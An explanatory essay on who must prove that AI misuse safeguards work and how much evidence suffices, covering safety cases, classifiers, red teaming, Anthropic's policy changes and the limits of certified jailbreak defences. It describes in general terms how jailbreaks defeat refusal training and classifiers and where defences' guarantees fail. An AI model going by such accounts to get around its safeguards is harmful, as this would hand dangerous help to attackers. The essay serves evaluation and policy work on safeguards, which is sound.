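# Burden of proof and standards of evidence for claims that AI safeguards prevent misuse

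## Misuse safeguards and the safety case

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from an AI model. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell general-purpose models to a wide public. The knowledge of biology or computer networks that makes such a model useful to a researcher would also be useful to someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a network. The companies say that their safeguards keep dangerous help from the wrong people. People outside the companies have to decide whether to believe this factual claim, so they need a view on who must provide evidence to whom and how much is enough.

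### The safeguards and the attacks on them

Developers combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a set that they expect leading companies to use. The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down requests that would help with the harm in question. The developer also adds classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. An input classifier rejects harmful requests before the model can answer. An output classifier then screens the request and the answer together, and blocks harmful answers.

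Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first defined three classes of use: prohibited, permissible but close to prohibited, and clearly permissible. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. Some scientists have legitimate reasons to ask the questions an attacker would, so Anthropic vets certain customers and exempts them from some of the blocking.

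Identity checks and account bans act on the user rather than the text. In the safeguards Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps making suspicious requests first loses access temporarily, then gets a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also checks identities at sign-up to stop banned users from quickly opening new accounts. It patches the safeguards by collecting known ways around them from its own logs, the internet and people it pays to report them, then retraining the model and the classifiers to resist them. The paper's hypothetical developer does this every 24 hours. Anthropic said in 2025 that it aimed to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks.

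A *jailbreak* is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A *universal jailbreak* is a reusable one that works across most harmful requests in a domain, though sources differ on the exact threshold. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because the experts it consulted about weapons said that most of the added danger lies in help with long, failure-prone processes, where a person has to come back to the model again and again. A single answer, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, matters much less, and Anthropic did not design its new safeguards to withhold it. Without a universal jailbreak, someone who needs dozens of answers would have to defeat the safeguards dozens of times.

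Developers measure how hard that is by using a *red team*, people or programs that attack the safeguard to test it. Most of the evidence that companies offer for their safeguards comes from some form of red teaming.

### The four parts of a safety case

Test results alone are not enough reason to believe that a system is safe. Engineers in other industries supply the reason with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Companies in those industries used to show safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow all the rules without ever examining whether its own plant was safe. In the nuclear industry,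 a regulator must now approve a safety case before it licenses anyone to build or operate. Interest in safety cases for advanced AI dates from about 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made them a research agenda (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. One is the *objective*, which states what "safe enough" means. They give the example of keeping the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The objective must concern an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" does not qualify because it describes a process, and a system tested this way might still be dangerous.

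The *argument* breaks the objective down into smaller claims which, if all true, imply that the developer has met it. The *evidence* for these claims consists of test results, expert judgements, mathematical models, and records of plans and procedures. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether the smaller claims together imply that the objective is met and whether the evidence supports each of them. A developer can fail either check. For example, excellent red-team results don't help if the developer never explains how they relate to deaths per year.

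The *scope* sets out the conditions under which all this holds: which version of the model, which safeguards, who has access, and for how long. It also contains the assumptions, so it deserves a careful reading. Buhl and colleagues give the example of assuming that a safeguard resists jailbreaking. A developer who includes this in the scope has assumed what an outsider most wants to see argued.

The reader of a safety case presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. They also report that critics have accused safety cases of creating false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review.

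### From "it cannot help" to "they cannot get at the help"

A safety case about misuse can centre on either of two arguments. In an *inability argument*, the developer claims that the model cannot give the harmful help, no matter who asks or how. In a *safeguard argument*, the developer grants that the model could help but claims that safeguards prevent users from getting that help. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, describes the safeguard argument as the claim that "the system is not capable of X, given existing safeguards".

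The inability argument is the easier of the two to support. In *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, a developer lists the ways a model might add to the risk of cyberattacks, chooses test tasks to represent each one, sets the test conditions, and connects the results to the main claim. The test is of the model itself, so if it fails even when testers do all they can to draw the ability out, the skill of its eventual users matters little. The result becomes less reliable over time as people find better ways to prompt the model and attach new tools to it, so Buhl and colleagues suggest including a margin for a year of such improvements.

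Whether a safeguard argument holds depends on the behavior of people the developer doesn't know, who can study the safeguards, try repeatedly and share what works. A new jailbreak can invalidate the argument even if the model hasn't changed. In the example that Clymer and colleagues work through, tests have already confirmed that the model without safeguards would give meaningful *uplift* (the added risk of harm that a model causes compared with a world without it), so any reassurance has to come from the safeguards.

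In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that models lacked dangerous capabilities. They did not expect this argument to hold for long, since models that keep improving must eventually gain those capabilities. They worried about relying on other arguments because the methods for supporting them were immature, and refusal training in particular had proved easy to get around.

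The change came within a year, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some test tasks related to such weapons, and several outside testers told the company that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the policy's threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, had improved less and did not come near the threshold,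 so the company could still argue that it lacked the ability to give such help.

OpenAI reached the same position two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, the company's threshold for "High" capability. As a precaution, OpenAI still treated the launch as High and switched on the safeguards for that level. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that this was a first for the company. OpenAI then did the same for gpt-5-thinking, one of its GPT-5 models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that "several developers" added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons.

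The companies made these decisions because they could no longer show that their models were harmless, as an inability argument requires, not because they had proof that a model was dangerous. A developer that is unsure whether its model can help someone cause harm needs a safeguard argument, unless it withholds the model or claims that society could absorb the harm.

### Five steps, and the gap in the fifth

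By then the UK AI Security Institute had published an outline of how to assess safeguards. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* came out in February 2025, with a template of questions for developers to answer. A short companion post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, goes through the five steps. Suppose a company is about to release a chat model that, without safeguards, would give a beginner real help towards a biological weapon. The entries below, including the figures, are invented.

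1. State the requirements. The institute suggests taking a rule for users ("users are not allowed to…") and turning it into a demand on the safeguards ("safeguards must prevent users from…"), with the attackers and the assumptions spelled out. The company writes: "Safeguards must prevent a lone person with an undergraduate science education, less than $30,000 and six months to spend from getting sustained help with a biological weapon. We assume that this person has not stolen the model."

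2. List the safeguards. The institute sorts them by function: system safeguards keep people who have access from drawing out harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep dangerous people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the rest effective over time. The company writes: "System: refusal training, input and output classifiers. Access: identity checks, account bans. Maintenance: cash rewards for reported jailbreaks, weekly retraining."

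3. Document the evidence. This can include red teaming of the whole system or of single parts, tests on fixed sets of questions, and automated attacks. The institute wants third parties either to gather some of the evidence or to assess it. The company writes: "Twenty outside red teamers worked for 1,000 hours in total. The most successful got complete answers to three of our ten test questions. A second firm checked the grading."

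4. Plan the reassessment. Safeguards that hold at release may fail later, as new jailbreaks appear. The company writes: "We will repeat the red teaming every three months, and within a week if a universal jailbreak turns up on a public forum."

5. Judge whether all this is sufficient. The developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it, preferably one that outsiders can criticise. The company writes: "Three answers out of ten after 1,000 hours meets our requirement, because…"

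The company can complete the first four entries by stating what it wants, what it has done and what it will do. To complete the fifth, it needs a rule for deciding whether "three out of ten after 1,000 hours" counts as "prevents", and the institute's steps don't include one. The three answers may have covered trivial stages of the work or the hardest ones, and a twenty-first red teamer might have got all ten. Two reviewers could therefore accept every figure in the file and still disagree about whether to release the model.

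The institute knew that this was unfinished. Later in 2025, in the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it asked which metrics should measure a safeguard and what thresholds on them would fit a given level of risk. The post introduced the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who offer one possible answer by converting red-team results into an estimate of risk. Buhl and colleagues had likewise found no consensus on the "bar" that a safety case must clear, and expected disagreement to grow as models became more capable. Companies' own policies often leave the bar out too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades such policies, gave one company 50% on this kind of evidence: the policy listed only "potential" checks, and the reviewers wanted it to describe what evidence would be sufficient. (They were discussing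 safeguards against a model that misbehaves of its own accord, but the missing piece is the same.)

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), written for the release of Claude Opus 4, shows how a developer handled the fifth step when nobody had set a standard for it. The report largely follows the institute's outline, from a requirement through a list of safeguards and test results to a verdict on sufficiency and a plan for monitoring. Company policy requires safeguards that make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic found this difficult to quantify because no solid real-world statistics exist on how often AI would help someone build such a weapon. It instead interpreted the requirement qualitatively, as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and place "significant obstacles" in them. It considered and rejected two stricter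 readings, one that would also cover unlikely paths and one that would demand safeguards that work every time, because it judged both to be out of proportion to their benefits and more than its policy required.

Anthropic acknowledges that it chose one interpretation of the policy and that there may be several reasonable ones. Under its interpretation, tests showing that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find were enough to justify the release. Someone who applied either of the stricter interpretations could accept the same test results and still conclude that the company had not justified the release.

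## Who has to prove what

When a developer and a reviewer read the same test results and disagree about release, people usually settle the dispute by saying that one side has the *burden of proof*. This phrase covers three rules, and lawyers have a term for each because a legislature can set them separately. The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence. The side with the *burden of persuasion* loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker accepts the claim.

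American law has a rule of each kind. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to run trials and hand over the results. If the trials leave it unclear whether the medicine works, the company can't sell it. The standard is "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, which is demanding but well short of certainty. A company can usually start selling vitamin pills and other dietary supplements without convincing anyone that they are safe. The regulator has to show that a supplement is dangerous to get it off the shelves, so the supplement stays on sale if the evidence is inconclusive.

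In the earlier invented example, the company's red teamers got complete answers to three of ten test questions in 1,000 hours, so the company has produced evidence. A reviewer who cannot tell whether three out of ten is good enough must say no if the company has the burden of persuasion, and yes if the company's critics have it.

People can also assign the burdens without noticing. If a company invites an outside team to look for dangers and releases the model when the team finds none, both burdens fall on the testers. They have to find a danger with the time and access the company gave them, and if they can't, the model is treated as safe.

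### The case for putting the burdens on developers

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose the opposite arrangement. By *affirmative safety* they mean a proactive case, made by the developer, that its activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. The mere absence of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. A regulator would name the categories of risk and set a threshold for each. Their illustrative threshold is 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. (They give no period for these figures, so a developer could not yet tell whether the limit applied per year or over the whole life of a model.)

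Several premises support placing the burden on developers, but they do not all support the same burden. One is that developers know their systems best. They hold the model, the training records and the logs of user requests, and outsiders see these only if the company agrees. This is a good reason to give developers the burden of production, since nobody else can produce much of the evidence.

The people who build a safeguard don't necessarily know how it will fail. Anthropic runs a "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks they find. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the bounty participants combined, and it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal in October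 2026 with an automated system, judging by its own comparison with bounties it had run since April. Until then, it could not claim to be better at breaking its own safeguards than a few hundred outsiders. A developer may also know less than an intelligence agency about who wants to attack. Whoever knows most about a system is also best placed to leave out unfavourable evidence, which is one argument for outside auditors.

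Developers profit from releasing a model, while an epidemic caused by its misuse would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them, so it seems fair that developers should pay for the evidence that their safeguards work. That doesn't mean the decision should go against them whenever the evidence is unclear, because users also lose when a regulator holds back a useful model. The argument from profit also doesn't apply to a university group that gives its model away, and few people would want a lower standard of evidence for a dangerous model just because it was free.

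The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to decide against developers when the evidence is unclear. A regulator that wrongly delays a release can later allow it, but nobody can undo an epidemic. The strength of this argument depends on the harm and the kind of release. Victims can repair the damage from many cyberattacks. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published. Delay can also do irreversible harm if the model would have sped up the search for a treatment that somebody needed.

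The remaining premise is that other dangerous industries already put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Wasil and colleagues point out that in the United States the designers of a nuclear reactor must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They also cite aviation, electrical engineering and infant cribs. But engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, and nobody has equivalent figures for a safeguard under attack. Wasil and colleagues accept that frequency standards suit systems that people understand well, and they count poor understanding as a source of risk in itself. The precedents show that societies are willing to put the burden on manufacturers, but not that AI developers could meet it.

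The choice of which industry to copy also matters. When an aviation regulator demands too much evidence, flying becomes more expensive and hardly anyone complains, but when a drug regulator does so, sick people go without medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration was criticised for authorising its first Covid vaccine later than Britain did, and then for approving an Alzheimer's drug on weak evidence. An AI regulator would probably be in a similar position to the drug regulator, because the models it held back would have had legitimate uses.

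### Is it a ban?

The most direct objection is that nobody can prove a model safe, so requiring developers to do so amounts to a ban. *Affirmative safety* itself lends support to this objection. Wasil and colleagues would like regulators to use evidence about a model's inner workings, but they concede that research on those workings has not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. They also find few formal guarantees of safety for leading models. Enforcing the rule loosely might not help, because regulators might end up demanding a document thousands of pages long, which only a company with a large compliance department could write, or a rigorous proof of something irrelevant, such as that the model never prints a particular insult.

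One reply is to replace "burden of proof" with "burden of evidence". A developer would then have to report, for example, how much effort its red teamers put in and what they found, but nobody would expect certainty. *Embedding safety in ML development* observes that most other safety fields work this way. People who fly aircraft or run nuclear plants manage risks rather than offer guarantees.

This answers the literal objection, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough. If a regulator demands more than anyone can supply, the requirement again amounts to a ban. The European Commission's proposed AI Act had a similar problem. It would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risks "as far as possible", with regard to the state of the art, and there is nearly always something more a developer could do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks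 in Europe’s proposed AI Act*, call this requirement unworkable, especially if regulators interpret it narrowly.

For misuse, "ban" also exaggerates what happens to a developer that cannot make its case, since it can still sell a weaker model or restrict the dangerous one to vetted customers. Some politicians do want an actual ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. Evidence of good safeguards would presumably make no difference under such a law, but it can satisfy a burden of proof.

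### The costs of caution

Another objection is that delay hurts people who mean no harm. A hospital's technicians might use a model to find security flaws in their network before a criminal does, and each month without it helps the criminal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

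Part of the reply is that a company can give vetted defenders early access while it gathers evidence for a wider release. This helps only the defenders that the company knows about, and a small hospital may not be one of them. The rest of the reply is that if delay does serious harm, a regulator should lower the standard of proof and accept weaker evidence from the developer, but the harm is no reason to make critics prove that the model is dangerous.

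The objection with the most effect in practice is about competition. If careful companies hold back their models until they have evidence that their safeguards work, and careless ones do not, the careless ones get the customers and the most advanced models. The public then faces the danger anyway, from companies with worse safeguards. This objection is hard to answer when one company takes on the burden of proof alone, but it is much weaker against a law that binds every company, because companies could then no longer gain an advantage by releasing models without the evidence.

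But a national law does not bind foreign developers. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's view that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A rule that delayed each American model by a few weeks would leave most of that lead intact, but a year's delay would erase it. How serious this objection is therefore depends on how long the evidence takes to gather, which depends on how strong it has to be.

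### How strong the evidence has to be

The standard of proof can be derived from the costs of getting the decision wrong. Suppose a regulator must accept or reject the claim that a model's safeguards are adequate, and believes with probability p that the claim is true. If it accepts a false claim, the public suffers a harm that costs C_harm. If it rejects a true one, the public goes without a useful model for a while, which costs C_delay. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the claim then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_harm, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_delay. The regulator should accept when accepting is cheaper:

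(1 − p) × C_harm < p × C_delay

This rearranges to:

p > C_harm / (C_harm + C_delay)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, roughly the "more likely than not" standard of a civil lawsuit. If wrongly accepting the claim is nine times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 99%, which lowers the acceptable chance that the claim is false from one in ten to one in a hundred. The formula requires certainty only if the delay from wrongly rejecting the claim does no harm.

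Two regulators can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the release. Suppose both think the claim is 95% likely to be true, and count the loss from delaying a safe release as 1. Rejecting the claim then has an expected loss of 0.95 for both. The regulator who thinks wrongly accepting the claim is 9 times as bad as delay calculates an expected loss from accepting of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 and accepts, while the one who thinks it is 99 times as bad calculates 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 and refuses.

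The result depends on disputed inputs. C_harm is the cost of an epidemic multiplied by the chance that inadequate safeguards would lead to one. When Anthropic tried to quantify its own requirement in 2025, it found that no solid statistics exist on that chance. C_harm also depends on other companies. If an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's model, this release adds less harm and the threshold falls.

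The threshold also depends on who calculates it. Suppose the ratio of harm from misuse to loss from delay is 99 to 1 for society, but the company would bear only a tenth of the harm and all of the loss from delay. The company's own ratio is 9.9 to 1, which gives a threshold of about 91%, compared with 99% for society. A company that is 95% sure of its safeguards could then in good faith release a model that society would have wanted it to hold back.

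There is no agreed p either. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too new for good quantitative analysis. If one expert puts p at 80% and another at 99.5%, the formula can't show which is right. It also leaves out the option a regulator sometimes has to wait for another round of tests. If those tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of persuasion.

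### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had put both burdens on itself, on paper. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed it not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not show that its safeguards did this, it would have to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the rule as a "binary trigger".

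The pledge was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The original 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

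Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. The policy now separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard of proof is in the recommendations for the industry. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should include a strong case that jailbreaks cannot get around the safeguards reliably and for long.

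Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as robust as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It expects to keep meeting the industry standard for this kind of weapon but does not guarantee that it will. In the February text, Anthropic also promises similar safeguards, over a wider range of uses, for models that could help expert teams develop new and far more destructive weapons, but it does not say that it expects to meet the corresponding standard.

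When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it cited competition and inconclusive evidence among its reasons. As with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that its models were dangerous. The models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, which was inconclusive too, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

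Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company treated the ambiguity as a reason for stricter safeguards of its own. But the ambiguity made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act too, because outside Anthropic the burden of persuasion was on whoever claimed that the models were dangerous.

The new policy adds to Anthropic's burden of production. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models, estimates the overall risk and explains why the benefits justify it. But the burden of persuasion is much lighter than before. Anthropic can conclude that the risk is high and still release the model if it believes the benefits are worth it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their reasoning relies heavily on the risks that competitors pose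 anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by how much they could speed up research, so a model could help a beginner make a weapon without meeting that definition.

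Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and reserve the right to relax them, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it is well ahead of them. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They still came to view the rewrite fairly positively, because they doubted that the company would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

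Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised its own standards. Anthropic had made no commitment to outsiders that required it to do this or would stop it from lowering those standards again.

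### What the law requires

Current law mostly imposes a burden of production. According to Anthropic's announcement, developers of the most advanced models must write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) and the EU AI Act's codes of practice. Williams and Freund add that developers must submit regular risk reports under the Californian law and safety reports under the European code. Unlike drug approval, none of these rules keeps a product off the market until a regulator is satisfied.

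In October 2026 the news site Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have put the burden of persuasion on the government. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Even then the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend it. (In June the government had needed no such order when export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5.)

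Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also thought the bill too weak, but he saw a reason to limit the government's emergency powers, which a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse.

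Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Six weeks later Amodei proposed a law that, by Mathur's account, would let regulators block a model's release, or even its training, if they considered the risk unacceptable. A judge who could not tell whether a model's safeguards worked would presumably have had to leave it on the market under the October draft, whereas a regulator with the same doubts might be able to block it because of them under the November proposal.

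## Why security can be disproved more easily than proved

Whoever bears the burden of persuasion, a single successful attack can show that a safeguard fails, while no number of failed attacks can show that it works. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards prevent users from getting help with a biological weapon. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The claim covers every input that any attacker might try.
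2. One input that gets the help contradicts the claim.
3. Testers can try only some of the inputs.
4. So tests can refute the claim, but they cannot establish it.

The limit in the third premise would remain even with a bigger budget. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10^100 different messages of only 20 tokens. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that the number of possible messages grows exponentially with length.

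Most of those messages are gibberish, but even the plausible attacks are too numerous to test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known techniques and counted more than 100 million ways of combining them. They ran 1,500 combinations, at most 0.0015% of the total. They left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, because these took too many resources to run at that scale. FAR.AI therefore treats its "Minimal Standard" as a test that can show a model is insecure but can't show that it is secure.

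Scientific theories are in a similar position, since they also cover more cases than anyone can check. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws this comparison with the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, and suggests that security claims should likewise improve through counterexamples. People rely on physics despite the unchecked cases, but relying on a security claim is riskier because attackers look for the cases that its testers missed.

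### What a proof assumes

Mathematicians can prove a claim about infinitely many cases without testing any of them, and cryptographers prove some security claims this way. They have done so for Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem is too hard for the eavesdropper's computer to solve. Nobody has proved that assumption. Cryptographers believe it because many capable people have tried and failed to solve the problem efficiently, so this security claim depends on failed attacks too.

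It also doesn't cover an eavesdropper who bribes one of the two people. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues more generally that a proof adds nothing that wasn't already in its assumptions, and that we can use it to draw conclusions about real outcomes only if we also assume that its formal statements describe the real system.

Researchers have looked for similar guarantees for language models. *Certified robustness* is a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter the result. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to try to confuse the safeguards. The defence runs a filter on the full message, then on the message without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these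 versions must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the defence rejects the message, whatever the attacker added.

This proof covers even additions that nobody has thought of yet, but it does not cover an attack that adds 21 tokens or rewords the request. The method can also handle tokens scattered through the message, but this takes an enormous amount of computation, since there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to delete 20 tokens from a message of 100. The proof applies only to requests that the filter would recognise as harmful without the additions. When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it recognised 92% of a standard set of harmful requests, a figure they measured by testing rather than proved.

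The assumptions behind a guarantee can also be false. Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to several copies of a message and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two small models and found that attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but never stopped succeeding entirely. According to one curve they fitted to the results, about 10% of attacks would still work after ten changes. They therefore replaced "always" with a probability, which a developer estimates by running known attacks. The new guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on which attacks the developer tried, and people want proofs partly to avoid that dependence.

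Proofs can also contain mistakes. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a majority vote over many copies of a message, each with some of its tokens hidden. At the preferred setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, and the paper reports a guarantee that typically holds when eight tokens are changed. But a single changed token would appear in about 70% of the copies, so in the worst case it could decide the vote.

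Let ρ be the chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The paper's theorem requires the winning verdict's lead, as a share of the vote, to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2 − 2ρ. At the preferred setting, ρ is 0.3 with one changed token, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the proof guarantees nothing at that setting.

### "Harmful help" has no formal definition

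Better mathematics could correct an error like that one, but it would not define failure for an AI safeguard. Cryptographers can define failure exactly, for instance as the eavesdropper learning the key, but nobody has an equally exact definition of what counts as help with a weapon. Whether an answer helps depends on whether it is correct, what the reader already knew and what else the reader could have found.

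Proving that a system never does something requires first defining that behaviour. Certified defences avoid defining harm directly by proving claims about a filter's verdicts. In the theorem by Kumar and colleagues, a request is harmful if the filter labels it harmful, so the theorem gives no protection against a dangerous request that the filter labels harmless.

Simple definitions of a successful attack can also be too broad. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model to repeat some harmful text. The output might count as a successful attack, even though the user already had the text. Researchers who attack models often don't define harm themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of "harmful" and only 5 developed their own. Most of the others borrowed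 a definition or relied on whatever the grading program marked as harmful.

An attack refutes the developer's claim only if people agree that the answer was harmful. When Timm and colleagues had pairs of specialists review their test requests, the specialists partly disagreed about which chemical and explosives requests were harmful. Their automated grader wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the responses that human reviewers did not identify as jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6% of those they did, so some counterexamples will go unnoticed. Refuting the claim is still much easier than proving it, because a critic has to be right about only one answer.

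### Claims that critics cannot lose

The asymmetry seems to favour critics, who need only one successful attack. Herley argues that it also lets people make claims that nobody can prove wrong. If a critic says that a company's safeguards are insecure and that someone will get past them, a successful attack would prove the claim, but a year without one would not refute it, because the attack might come later. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that someone will guess it.

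The claim that a measure is necessary has the same defect. If a critic says that no model is secure without identity checks, a company can refute this only by showing a model that is secure without them. But nobody can observe that a model is secure, only that nobody has broken it so far.

A critic might make the weaker claim that identity checks improve security. If companies with and without the checks suffer equally often from misuse, the critic can reply that the checks are a backup, which makes a difference only when other safeguards fail. The critic can also reply that attackers have found an easier route for the moment, or that attacks are so rare that a difference would show only after years of data on millions of users. Any of these replies may be correct. But if the critic would accept no result as evidence against the checks, the claim gives a company no reason to expect that adopting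 them will reduce attacks.

Herley mainly worries that security measures then accumulate, because a new attack can always justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Experts tell people to use a different strong password for every account, and he cites a calculation that following this advice for 100 accounts would mean memorising as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. With AI safeguards, much of the burden would fall on legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions a classifier blocks.

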